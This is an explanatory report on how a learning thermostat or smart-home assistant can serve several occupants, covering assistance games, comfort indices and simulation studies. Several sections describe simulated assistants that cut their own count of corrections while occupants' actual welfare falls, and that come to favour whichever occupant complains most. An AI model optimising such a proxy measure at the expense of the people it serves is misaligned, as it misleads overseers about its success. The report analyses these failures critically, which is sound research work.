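# Learning the preferences of several people who share one environment: conflicting rewards, conflicting comfort and one assistant

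## The problem of one room, several people and one learning assistant

Two people share a room with one thermostat. One is comfortable at 20 °C and the other at 24 °C. Whenever either person changes the target temperature (the set-point), the thermostat learns from the change and adjusts its later choices so that fewer changes should be needed. Someone alone in the room could reasonably hope for this to work, but when a setting suits one of these two people, the other will change it, and both may want to change a setting halfway between.

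The thermostat is a small example of the wider problem in artificial intelligence of how a machine should act for several people when it has to learn their preferences and one action affects them all. In this report, the machine is called the assistant. A principal is a person on whose behalf it acts, and an occupant is a principal who is in the shared room or home. A correction is an occupant's own change to the set-point, which the assistant uses as feedback. Most of the theory concerns one human and one machine, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out, although recommendation systems and self-driving cars affect many people at once.

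### How an assistant learns from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward that it receives after each action. A state describes the situation at a given moment, an action is something the system can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. For example, *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) simulates a smart home whose state consists of the temperature, the humidity and the occupant's current activity. The home's actions raise, hold or lower the temperature or humidity, and it receives a reward of -1 each time the occupant changes a setting.

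The system looks for the policy with the largest expected total of rewards over time. In that total a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods keep a table of Q-values for this purpose. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the method revises the entry:

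Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. If the home warms the room while the occupant is resting and the occupant turns the heating down, the reward of -1 lowers the Q-value of warming in that state. After enough repetitions, some other action has a higher value, and the home stops warming the room when the occupant is resting. During training, the home also occasionally takes a random action, less often over time, in case it has overlooked a better one.

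That reward counts corrections, which is a different thing from comfort. An occupant who walks out of the room makes no corrections either.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the person values it. The method relies on the assumption that people act to get what they value, at least most of the time. Suppose a room is at 22 °C and an assistant assigns equal probability to the occupant preferring 20 °C or 24 °C. Suppose also that someone who prefers 24 °C would make nine in ten corrections upward and the rest downward, by mistake or for some passing reason, and that someone who prefers 20 °C would do the reverse. One upward correction then raises the probability that the occupant prefers 24 °C from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to almost 0.99.

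How much error a robot expects from a person affects how well it learns that person's preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) varied how rational a simulated robot assumed its human to be, and an intermediate assumption worked best. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from watching, and one that assumed near-perfect behaviour also did badly. Many different reward functions predict the same perfect behaviour, so the human could not show the robot which one was right.

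### The assistance game with one principal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a person's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if no one is watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows where the spare beans are.

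Their remedy was to describe the situation as a game between two players, now called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter θ that encodes what the human values is drawn at random from a distribution both players know, but only the human observes its value. At every step, both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ. Because they share this reward, the robot has to learn what the human values to score well, and the human gains from a well-informed robot. The rules therefore don't need to include teaching or learning as separate goals.

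In one example of this incentive, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If only the human's own items counted, two staples would be the best choice, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of both, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, although someone working alone would do so only at 0.5.

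Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot estimated the human's reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations chosen to perform the task well. In larger, similar games, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, again found that the human teaches in the solution and that the robot does better when it interprets the behaviour as teaching. Similarly, an occupant who could tolerate 23 °C tonight may still get up and set the thermostat to 24 °C, because it can learn from that small effort to keep many later evenings warmer.

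Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a single user build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. On average, 16 participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

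*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change from round to round. Over a long run, the human and the assistant together earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. This limit applies even in the easy case, where there is only one human and the assistant has the same goal.

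### What a second principal changes

When several people share an assistant, each has a private reward function, and the assistant has to maximise some combination of them. Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that because people's preferences differ, no assistant can match everyone's perfectly. In the room with the thermostat, no set-point is best for both the person who prefers 20 °C and the person who prefers 24 °C, so whatever the assistant maximises must differ from what at least one of them wants.

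The argument for honest teaching fails here because it depended entirely on the shared reward. Fickinger and colleagues describe the game with several principals as "no longer fully cooperative", since each person may now gain by misreporting, that is, by acting as if they had different preferences. Someone who wants 24 °C and expects the assistant to average everyone's requests has a reason to ask for 28 °C.

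A second person complicates the learning even if everyone is completely honest. The earlier assistant, which gave equal odds to 20 °C and 24 °C, might now receive one upward and one downward correction. If it assumes that both came from the same person, they cancel out and the odds return to even. If it can tell who made which correction, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right preference for each person, but it still has no grounds for choosing a temperature.

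### Putting a number on thermal comfort

To work out what a setting costs each person, a researcher needs a measure of comfort. The most widely used is the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed from experiments in climate chambers with 1,396 subjects, mostly of college age. The current edition of the international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), starts from the principle that thermal sensation depends mainly on the heat balance of the body as a whole. The formula takes six inputs:

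- air temperature
- mean radiant temperature, which reflects the warmth of the surrounding surfaces
- humidity
- air speed
- the insulation of a person's clothing
- metabolic rate, the heat that the body produces at a given level of activity

The Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) ranges from -3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A person usually counts as comfortable between -0.5 and +0.5. A companion index, the Predicted Percentage Dissatisfied, converts the PMV into the share of people likely to feel too warm or too cool.

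Four of the six PMV inputs describe the room, so two occupants in the same air can have different PMVs only if their clothing or activity differs. To represent someone who likes warmth, a modeller has to give that person lighter clothing or less activity. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) models three people who differ in these two ways, and each person's satisfaction falls as their PMV moves away from zero in either direction. This method can represent a conflict between someone cleaning the house and someone writing at a desk, but not one between two people at the same desk, in similar clothes, who prefer different temperatures.

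People do disagree about thermal comfort. The PMV predicts the average vote of a group, but designers also apply it to individuals. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared its predictions with 56,771 votes from field studies around the world. The prediction fell in the same category as the individual's vote in only 34 per cent of cases, and the average error was about one point on the scale. The PMV was little better at predicting group averages away from neutral. Where it predicted "hot", the average occupant felt only slightly warm. A simple model that used only air temperature was more accurate on the same data.

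*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that models fitted to one person have been more accurate than the PMV by more than 30 to 50 per cent in recent work. However, these models need feedback from that person over a long period, which a guest or a new flatmate has not yet given. A possible shortcut is to use data from people who resemble the newcomer, with as little as one answer from the newcomer, but *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) found no support for the claim that this improves predictions.

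An average can also hide the discomfort of people who share a room. If one occupant votes -2 and the other +2, their mean vote is zero, the ideal score, although both are uncomfortable. A shared heating and cooling system nevertheless needs one number to act on. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tried several ways of computing it, including an average that gives more weight to people in greater discomfort. The choice of weights favours some occupants over others, even where it looks purely statistical.

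### Two kinds of conflict

The people who prefer 20 °C and 24 °C disagree about the setting itself. How serious the conflict is depends on how much their comfort bands overlap. If one person is comfortable from 19 to 22 °C and the other from 21 to 25 °C, any setting between 21 and 22 °C suits both, and the assistant's task is to find one. If the bands do not overlap, every setting leaves at least one person uncomfortable.

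People may also differ in how comfort relates to the other things they value, so that their reward functions have different structures. Suppose two people both like 22 °C, and their room has drifted to 25 °C. One is absorbed in a film, stays and turns the temperature down. The other is only half interested and leaves to do something else. The assistant receives a correction only from the first, even though both prefer the same temperature. If its reward counts only corrections, the departure does not lower that reward, so the assistant will tend to serve the person who stays and makes corrections. The person who left may come back to a room set to suit someone else.

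Suman and colleagues built this difference into their simulated occupants, who can continue an activity, leave it or adjust the room. Each occupant gets an intrinsic reward from its activities and comfort, which the smart home does not observe. An occupant with a low discount factor cares mostly about near-term rewards and switches activities readily, while one with a high discount factor tends to persist. When two such occupants shared a home, unintended behaviour appeared in pairs whose comfort ranges overlapped less and whose reward structures differed.

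The two kinds of conflict need different remedies. Measuring each person's comfort band more accurately helps with a dispute over the setting, at least where the bands overlap. It does little to help someone who leaves without touching the thermostat, because the assistant has no way to interpret that person's silence.

Where no setting satisfies everyone, the assistant needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one choice. Under the sum rule, it chooses the setting with the largest total reward, Σ R_h, where R_h is the reward of person h. Under the worst-off rule, it chooses the setting that makes the smallest R_h as large as possible. The two rules can lead to different choices even with only two occupants. Suppose each degree away from 24 °C bothers the warmth-lover twice as much as each degree away from 20 °C bothers the other occupant. The sum rule then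 gives 24 °C and the worst-off rule about 22.7 °C.

Both rules assume that each person's reward function is known, but a thermostat can observe only corrections, silences and departures. Can an assistant learn each occupant's preferences from this evidence when one person's correction changes the room for the other? If so, whose preferences should prevail when they conflict? Since someone will often have to accept less than they wanted, what is good enough for each person?

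## A simulated smart home with one occupant

An assistant that cannot learn from one person's corrections is unlikely to cope with two people's. Suman and colleagues began with a single occupant. They simulated both a smart home that learns which settings the occupant leaves alone and a person who learns how to get the most out of a series of activities in that home. In BINUS University's *How Smart Homes Alter Human Behavior* (2022), Rivest explained that they simulated both because the home and the person are each trying to maximise a reward, so each might change its behaviour in response to the other.

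### How the home learns

The home's actions depend on the temperature, the humidity and the current activity, and it loses one point for each correction. A small example with invented numbers shows how a single Q-learning update changes its table.

Suppose the occupant is resting at 22 °C, and the home's table holds a value of −0.4 for warming the room and −0.5 for leaving it alone. The home warms the room and the occupant turns the heating down, which costs the home a point. Suppose also that the best value available in the new state is −0.2, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The revised value of warming is then

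0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × (−0.2)) = −0.79

Leaving the room alone now has the higher value, so the home will normally do that the next time the occupant rests at 22 °C.

The home only records which moves, in which situations, tended to lead to corrections. It never estimates what temperature the occupant likes. Because the record is a table with a separate entry for each situation, what the home learns at 22 °C does not carry over to 23 °C, or to 22 °C during a workout.

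The home also has no input that identifies the occupant. In a thesis on the same simulations, *Impact of Reinforcement Learning Enabled Smart Homes on Humans*, Suman acknowledges that the design "lacks personalization for the occupant". If someone with different tastes moves in and does the same activities, the home treats them as the previous occupant until enough corrections have changed the table. Suman's modified version continually estimates which simulated person the occupant is. It picked the right person 98 per cent of the time among two people, but only 67 per cent among five.

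### How the simulated person decides

Suman and colleagues modelled the occupant with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits decisions into levels. At the upper level, the person chooses rest, leisure or workout. At the lower level, the person decides at each time-step whether to continue that activity, leave it, or adjust the temperature or humidity, so activities vary in length.

Two learned values determine whether the person stays with the current activity. Q_c is the value of finishing it, and Q_e is the value of what the other activities offer. Leaving is the better choice when Q_e is larger than Q_c. Someone halfway through a workout may have a high Q_c because the end is near, and so may be harder to draw away than someone who has just started.

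The reward for finishing an activity usually comes later, so Q_c depends heavily on the person's discount factor. A reward 20 steps away counts for about 12 per cent of its full value at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 82 per cent at 0.99. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 may therefore abandon a long activity even in a perfectly comfortable room.

Adjusting the room takes time-steps that the person could have spent on the activity, but it makes the remaining steps more comfortable. The person saves that time if the home has already chosen a good setting. Otherwise, they must adjust the room, put up with the discomfort, or switch to another activity if one looks better.

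### Two ways to count discomfort

The study uses two reward functions for its simulated people, which differ in how they treat discomfort, d. In the first, called the "cost-only reward" here, discomfort only lowers the reward for continuing an activity. The second, called the "relief reward" here, also adds d to the reward for leaving.

A simplified version with one-step lookahead shows how much difference this makes. Let c be the reward for continuing in a comfortable room and e the reward for leaving.

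| | Continuing pays | Leaving pays | The person leaves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-only reward | c − d | e | d > c − e |
| Relief reward | c − d | e + d | d > (c − e) / 2 |

Under the relief reward, the person leaves at half the discomfort it would take under the cost-only reward. For example, if continuing is worth 6 and leaving is worth 4, the person leaves once d passes 1 under the relief reward and once it passes 2 under the cost-only reward. In the full model, Q_c and Q_e also include later rewards, so the threshold will not be exactly half, but it will still be lower.

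Rewarding a person for escaping discomfort makes some sense, since people do feel relief when they leave a stuffy room. But the simulated person switches activities inside one home, where the air is the same whatever they do, so a switch can help only by changing how much heat the body produces. In a hot room, someone who stops exercising will cool down, while someone who stops watching a film to exercise will feel worse. The relief reward encourages both switches. Some of the activity switching that Suman and colleagues observed is therefore a result of how they built the simulated person, and would have been less likely under the cost-only reward.

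### Four people, with and without the home

Suman and colleagues simulated four people, A, B, C and D, and described each by metabolic rates, a reward function and a comfort band. Because PMV depends on metabolic rate, the best setting is lower for a workout than for rest and varies from person to person.

In the first three experiments, only one of these people lived in the home at a time. The table gives the number of time-steps each person spent adjusting the settings and the mean reward each received, with and without the assistant.

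| Person | Steps adjusting, without | Steps adjusting, with | Mean reward, without | Mean reward, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The assistant cut the time A spent on the settings by about half and B's by more than a third. But A's reward rose by only 7 points, less than 3 per cent, and B's by only 1 point. Both had been managing well enough on their own, so the assistant had little to improve.

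C and D lost far more than A and B gained. C's reward fell by 67 points, about a quarter, and D's by 54. C also spent ten more steps adjusting the room than with no assistant. According to BINUS University, Rivest called the extra time people spent changing the temperature and their activities "the opposite of the smart home objective".

Suman and colleagues write that D improved with the smart home, but their table shows more time spent adjusting and a lower reward for D. The text and the table cannot both be right. The assistant made life worse for C and, if the table is right, for D as well, which would be two of the four people. C's result is therefore safer to build on than D's.

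If D's numbers hold, they illustrate why a count of corrections is a poor measure of how well someone is doing. D's time spent adjusting, the column closest to what the home is meant to reduce, rose by only four steps, while D's reward fell by more than a fifth. Someone monitoring the home by its own score would have missed most of the decline in D's reward.

Rewards are also hard to compare between people. Without the assistant, C scored 264 and A scored 253, but C was not necessarily better off, because a reward function that rewards leaving uses a different scale from one that does not. It is more meaningful to compare the same person's scores with and without the assistant.

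### Why C leaves

C has the relief reward, and the learned values of Q_c and Q_e explain its behaviour. When the home controls the settings, the value of the other activities comes to exceed the value of finishing the current one, so C leaves early. Discomfort lowers C's reward for continuing and raises its reward for leaving.

The reward function was probably not the only cause, though. C had the same reward function in the run without the assistant and got the highest score of the four. In that run, C could set the room to its own liking and stay with an activity. The relief reward made C quick to leave an uncomfortable room, but the discomfort itself must have come from the change in the home.

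The home's design could also prolong the problem. The current activity is one of the home's inputs, so when C gives up a workout for a rest, the home looks up a different part of its table and may begin to change the temperature. If the new setting does not suit C either, C has another reason to adjust it or switch activities again. This would explain why C both spent more time on the thermostat and switched activities more, since each new activity can require another adjustment. Suman's thesis also lists frequent changes of activity and more time spent getting the temperature and humidity right as symptoms.

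The home receives no penalty when C leaves an activity, so its training doesn't directly push it to keep C there. A designer could add a penalty for abandoned activities, but the home would then need a way to distinguish someone who leaves because of the heat from someone who just wants to stop.

### Which person the home had learned from

The study leaves unclear a detail that affects how to interpret C's result. Suman and colleagues write that A was "used to train the SHS" (smart home system), but also that each person was trained together with the home for 150 further episodes (complete runs of the simulation).

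The home may have largely fixed its habits on A before C moved in, in which case the obvious remedy would be to let it learn from C. Alternatively, it may have kept learning from C through all 150 episodes without the two reaching a good arrangement. That would be more worrying, because more of the same training might not help. The account by BINUS University is consistent with both explanations. It attributes the misaligned behaviour to a home that was slightly wrong about what the person preferred, but does not establish whether the home had the chance to correct itself.

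Caution is also needed because the people are simulated, with three activities and a hand-written reward function. The people and the home are all small learners that store their values in tables, and a larger model that could generalise from one temperature to the next might correct its mistakes sooner. Etemad said it would be interesting to collect real data and compare it with the simulations. Until someone does, C is best taken as showing that an assistant can reduce corrections for one person and make things worse for another. The simulations do not show how many real people are like C.

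### A thermostat that learns from complaints

C's losses began when the home chose the wrong settings. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Korkusuz (2024) tested how wrong a thermostat is likely to be if it can learn only from complaints. The test used a simpler occupant, who never learns or leaves and only complains.

The thermostat controlled a detailed simulation of a real room in Amsterdam. Every 15 minutes it received the outdoor temperature, the room's air temperature and humidity, and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, and chose a set-point between 18 and 36 °C. Korkusuz trained it on a year of Amsterdam weather and tested it on a year of Groningen weather. The simulated office worker wore fairly warm clothes and was most comfortable at around 20 to 22 °C.

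Korkusuz trained one version of the thermostat on the PMV itself, with a penalty equal to the distance from neutral. The other version lost a point for each complaint and got no other information about the person. At each time-step the probability of a complaint was

P = k (e^(s·PMV − c) + e^(−s·PMV − c))

where k sets how willing the person is to complain, s how sharply complaints increase with discomfort, and c how much the person tolerates. The formula caps the result at 1.

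The thermostat trained on the PMV held the room at about 21 °C and kept the PMV within 0.2 of neutral. The one trained on complaints settled at about 25 °C, and the PMV's average distance from neutral stayed below 0.6. Korkusuz describes this as close to the accepted comfort range of −0.5 to +0.5, and as a rough estimate of the person's preference. The description is fair for the PMV, but 25 °C is three degrees above the top of the range this person likes best. The weather files were averaged and varied little, so the task was close to finding one good temperature and staying there. Leaving the thermostat set to 21 °C would have worked better than training it on complaints.

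The complaint formula helps to explain the gap. With k at 0.1, as in the main run, and s and c at their defaults of 1 and 2, a perfectly comfortable person still complains about 2.6 times a day. At a PMV of 0.6, that rises to about 3.1. The thermostat therefore had to detect a difference of roughly one complaint every two days among complaints unrelated to its choices. During training, the rate levelled off at between 2.8 and 3 a day, near the minimum.

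Korkusuz also suspected these unfounded complaints, and tried a version of the person who never complains at neutral. Control got worse, with the set-point rising to about 28 °C and the average distance from neutral reaching almost 1. By the end of training, complaints had fallen to about one a week, which gave the thermostat very little to learn from. Making the person more willing to complain did not reliably improve control either.

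A count of complaints also leaves out their direction. A person using a real thermostat turns it up or down, often to a particular number, but Korkusuz's thermostat received the same −1 whether the person was too hot or too cold. In the simulation by Suman and colleagues, the person's adjustment does change the temperature, which the home then receives as an input, but the reward is the same −1 for a small adjustment as for a large one.

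Korkusuz's simulation makes C's case more plausible. Its occupant reacted in the simplest way possible, yet a thermostat that learned from complaints still missed the best temperature by several degrees. C shows the harm such an error could do when the occupant is free to react by giving up what they were doing.

Korkusuz proposes adding more simulated people to give the thermostat more to learn from. If ten people share a room, the number who complain at once roughly indicates how far the setting is from a good one, and this total is steadier than one person's complaints. This works well if all ten want roughly the same temperature. If half are comfortable at 20 °C and half at 24 °C, and all complain by the same formula, the total number of complaints will be lowest around 22 °C, where nobody is fully comfortable. Korkusuz recognises that differing preferences raise a problem of fairness,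 and leaves it to future work.

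## The same simulated home with two occupants

C did badly with the assistant when living alone. When Suman and colleagues moved C in with A, C stopped switching activities, even though the two had different tastes. They had begun doing their activities in a different order, which left them with less to disagree about.

Experiments 4 to 7 of the study have two occupants, pairing A with B, A with C, C with a near copy of C, and A with D. Experiment 5 is the most informative because A and C differ in both their reward functions and their thermal preferences. The table shows how many time-steps each person spent adjusting the room when living alone and in the three pairings of different people.

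| Experiment | Person | Alone, no assistant | Together, no assistant | Together, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 21 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | A | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | C | 26 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | A | 21 | 11 | 5 |
| 7 | D | 22 | 6 | 3 |

### What company does and what the assistant does

Most of the reduction comes from living with another person. With no assistant, A spent 21 steps adjusting the room when living alone and 11 when living with B. The assistant had achieved the same cut, from 21 to 11, when A lived alone. It makes sense that living with B would help if the two like similar settings, because when one of them fixes the temperature, the other doesn't have to.

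A and C made 16 corrections together, while one of them alone would have made more than 20. Dividing the same corrections between them would not have lowered the total, so if the runs are comparable, A and C also had less to correct.

The assistant then reduced A's steps from 7 to 6 and C's from 9 to 6. Total corrections, the assistant's own measure of success, fell by a quarter. But C's mean reward barely changed, from 287 to 288, and A's fell from 286 to 276, even though the assistant had raised A's by 7 points when A lived alone.

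Someone can correct the room less often and still be worse off, because a correction takes time and is only worthwhile if the discomfort is bad enough. Suppose that A has 20 steps of an activity left and would lose 8 points of reward in the time it takes to adjust the room. A will then put up with any discomfort that takes away less than 0.4 points per step. An assistant that loses points only for corrections gains nothing by reducing the discomfort further, so A could lose almost 8 points without ever touching the thermostat. These numbers are invented, and the study does not establish that this is why A lost out, but the home's reward allows it.

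C's improvement is much larger than anything the assistant achieved in this pairing. Under the assistant, C scored 288 when living with A and 197 when living alone. The assistant worked the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from living with A.

### How the two fit their activities together

Suman and colleagues attribute C's recovery to A and C reordering their activities so that their bodies produced similar amounts of heat at any given time. According to BINUS University, people in the two-person runs reordered their tasks to spend less time changing the temperature.

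PMV depends on metabolic rate, so A and C want different settings if one exercises while the other rests, but one setting may suit them both if their activities are equally strenuous.

They can reach such an arrangement without communicating. When C happens to choose an activity that suits the temperature A has set, the room is comfortable and C earns more reward by continuing. The learned value of finishing that activity rises, so C becomes more likely to choose it in the same circumstances. A learns in the same way from C's settings, and over many episodes each adapts to what the other does.

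An example with invented metabolic rates shows how much reordering the occupants' activities can help. One person watches films for leisure (1.0) and runs for exercise (3.0). The other dances for leisure (2.8) and stretches for exercise (1.3). If they take their leisure together and exercise together, the gaps between their rates are 1.8 and 1.7, which total 3.5. If one watches a film while the other stretches, and one runs while the other dances, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, which total 0.5.

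The same calculation can be done with the metabolic rates that Suman and colleagues assigned to A and C. Each person has three activities, so there are six ways to pair them. If A and C always do the same activity at the same time, the three gaps between their rates add up to 1.5. The best pairing reduces the total to 0.2. The study describes A doing activity 0 while C does activity 1, and A doing activity 2 while C does activity 0. If A also does activity 1 while C does activity 2, the total is about 0.5.

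This supports the explanation, since the pairing in the study removes about two-thirds of the mismatch. A better pairing exists, but the two people may not reach it because each learns separately and cares only about their own reward. Switching to another complete pairing requires a person to move at least two activities, and moving only one might spoil a match that already works. Activities also vary in length, so even a well-matched pair will drift out of sync.

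The totals also show that the three activities cannot have the same order of heat output for A and C. If they did, the gap would be smallest when both people did the same thing at the same time, but another pairing does much better. In a real home, by contrast, exercise warms nearly everyone more than rest does, so the same pressure to narrow the gap might lead two people to exercise together.

These simulated people also lose nothing by rearranging their day. Neither has a job that starts at nine, a child to put to bed or a preference for exercising before breakfast. A real person who moved a workout to the evening because the living room was too warm in the afternoon would be inconvenienced, but an assistant that counts corrections would record the change as an improvement.

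A and C rearranged their activities both with and without the assistant, so the lack of conflict between them was due mostly to their own adjustments rather than to the assistant.

Matching would be simpler for C and its near copy in Experiment 6. Their metabolic rates are almost the same, so they would only need to do the same activity at the same time.

### When both people are harder to please

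The arrangement between A and C depends on some tolerance in what each finds comfortable. When Suman and colleagues reran the pairing with a comfort band of only ±0.25 on the PMV scale for both people, activity switching returned, and for C it was worse with the assistant than without. The study presents this rerun only in graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the figures in the table.

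Some simple arithmetic shows why a narrower band would matter. Suppose two people's PMVs differ by δ at any given setting, and each is comfortable within ±b. The best that a thermostat can do for both is to put one at −δ/2 and the other at +δ/2. They are then both comfortable only if

δ ≤ 2b

Two people can share a setting if their PMVs differ by no more than a full point under the usual band of ±0.5, or half a point under ±0.25. If their PMVs are 0.8 apart, for example, a suitable setting exists only under the wider band. A and C had reduced the gap between their metabolic rates without removing it, and the remaining difference, which was harmless before, may have caused discomfort.

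But a narrower band also makes each person harder to please, so C might have switched more often with a band of ±0.25 even when living alone. Measuring how much of the switching came from sharing the home would require comparing this run with one in which C had the same band but lived alone.

The rerun rules out one interpretation of Experiment 5, that adding a second occupant is enough to correct C's behaviour. A second occupant helped C when the two could find settings that both would tolerate. This fits Suman's thesis, which reports that some pairs behaved normally while others showed the same unexpected behaviour as a single occupant.

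The assistant may have made things harder for C by changing the conditions that A and C were adapting to. Without the assistant, the temperature changes only when A or C changes it, so each has a fairly steady pattern to learn from. The assistant may also change it whenever someone starts a new activity. A small change can push someone with a narrow comfort band out of comfort, though it makes no difference to someone with a wide one. This is a guess, but it is consistent with C's behaviour when living alone with the assistant.

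### Does the assistant serve whoever corrects it more?

Suman and colleagues also claim that the home becomes biased towards the occupant who gives it more feedback. This would be important because the assistant would then be settling conflicts by a rule that nobody chose, but the study's evidence for the claim is weak.

In Experiment 4, A corrected the room more often than B did. The assistant cut the steps A spent adjusting the room from 11 to 5 (55 per cent) and B's from 6 to 3 (50 per cent). The percentage savings would have been equal if B's steps had fallen to 2.7. A saved six steps and B three, but A had more steps to save because A made more corrections.

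A was also the person Suman and colleagues had trained the home on. Even if the difference in savings were larger, it could have come from that earlier training rather than from how often A gave feedback.

Experiment 5 avoids this problem because C made more corrections than A. C saved three steps out of nine, or 33 per cent, and A saved one out of seven, or 14 per cent. C also kept its reward, while A lost ten points. This result fits the claim better than Experiment 4 does, but it still rests on a difference of two time-steps in one pairing.

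Experiment 7 adds nothing on this point. Its four step counts for A and D are identical to those for A and B in Experiment 4. The numbers are small enough that this could be a coincidence, but a copying error is at least as likely. D needed 22 steps when living alone and B only 13, so it is surprising that they behaved so similarly with A. The text and the table also conflict on D's results with one occupant.

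A better test would keep two people's preferences fixed and vary only how readily each of them corrects the temperature. If the temperature then moved towards the preference of whoever corrected it more, the difference in feedback would be the only explanation.

### A worked example of the bias

The claim is plausible even though the evidence is weak, because it follows from the quantity the home minimises. As an invented example, suppose one person is comfortable from 19 to 21 °C and the other from 23 to 25 °C. When uncomfortable, the first person corrects the temperature in 60 per cent of time-steps and the second in 20 per cent. Neither corrects it when comfortable.

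| Setting | Who is uncomfortable | Expected penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | The person who likes it warm | 0.2 |
| 22 °C | Both | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 24 °C | The person who likes it cool | 0.6 |

The home gets its best score at 20 °C, so it will learn to choose that temperature. The compromise at 22 °C scores worst of the three because it leaves both people uncomfortable. If the home lost only one point when both made a correction in the same step, the penalty at 22 °C would be 0.68, and the ranking would stay the same.

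The home always chooses the temperature preferred by the person who corrects it more often, and it would do so even if the difference in correction rates were much smaller. With rates of 0.21 and 0.20, it would still choose 20 °C every time.

For comparison, suppose there is no assistant and each person, when making a correction, sets the room to the middle of their own band. The room then stays at 20 °C for an average of five steps before the person who likes warmth changes it, and at 24 °C for an average of less than two before the other person does. It is at 20 °C about three-quarters of the time, so the person who likes warmth is comfortable for the remaining quarter. There are 0.3 corrections per step, and each person makes half of them.

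The two occupants share the thermostat, though unequally, until the home gets an assistant that has learned to return the room to 20 °C immediately after every correction. Corrections then fall by a third, to 0.2 per step, which is a success by the assistant's measure. But all of them now come from the person who likes warmth, who makes a third more corrections than before and gets almost no benefit from them.

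Neither person in any of the table's pairings made more corrections with the assistant than without it. This suggests that the simulated pairs were not in such stark conflict, either because their comfort bands overlapped or because they had matched their activities.

With more people, the home adds up the correction rates of everyone who is uncomfortable. In symbols, it chooses the temperature T that minimises

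Σ p_h u_h(T)

where p_h is how often person h makes a correction when uncomfortable, and u_h(T) is 1 if T makes that person uncomfortable and 0 if it does not. This is a version of the sum rule in which each person's discomfort counts in proportion to how readily they use the thermostat. If a second person who likes warmth moves in, also with a correction rate of 0.2, the penalty at 20 °C rises to 0.4. That is still below 0.6, so one active person outvotes two quiet ones. It would take four quiet people to win.

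The bias arises because the home treats silence as comfort. The 2024 paper *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* examines a related problem in theory, in which a platform chooses what to show its users and learns from their clicks, likes and comments. Some content provokes more reactions for reasons unrelated to how much people benefit from it. How the learning method handles these different rates can change what people see, even if the platform's objective matches their interests.

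A designer could compensate for the different correction rates in the thermostat example by giving more weight to corrections from someone who rarely makes them. If each correction counts for 1/p_h, one from the person who likes it cool counts for about 1.7 and one from the person who likes it warm counts for 5. The expected penalty is then 1 at 20 °C, 1 at 24 °C and 2 at 22 °C. This weighting no longer favors either person, but it gives the home no basis for choosing between 20 °C and 24 °C. It also requires a record of who made each correction, which the home in the study does not have, and the rate at which that person makes corrections when uncomfortable.

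### Correction rates in real homes

The example assumes that people correct a slightly unsuitable room as often as a very unsuitable one, but real people don't. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) modelled how long people take to override a thermostat, using data donated by owners of internet-connected ecobee thermostats. On average, people made a change of 2 °F (about 1 °C) after roughly 30 minutes and a change of 8 °F (about 4.5 °C) after 15.

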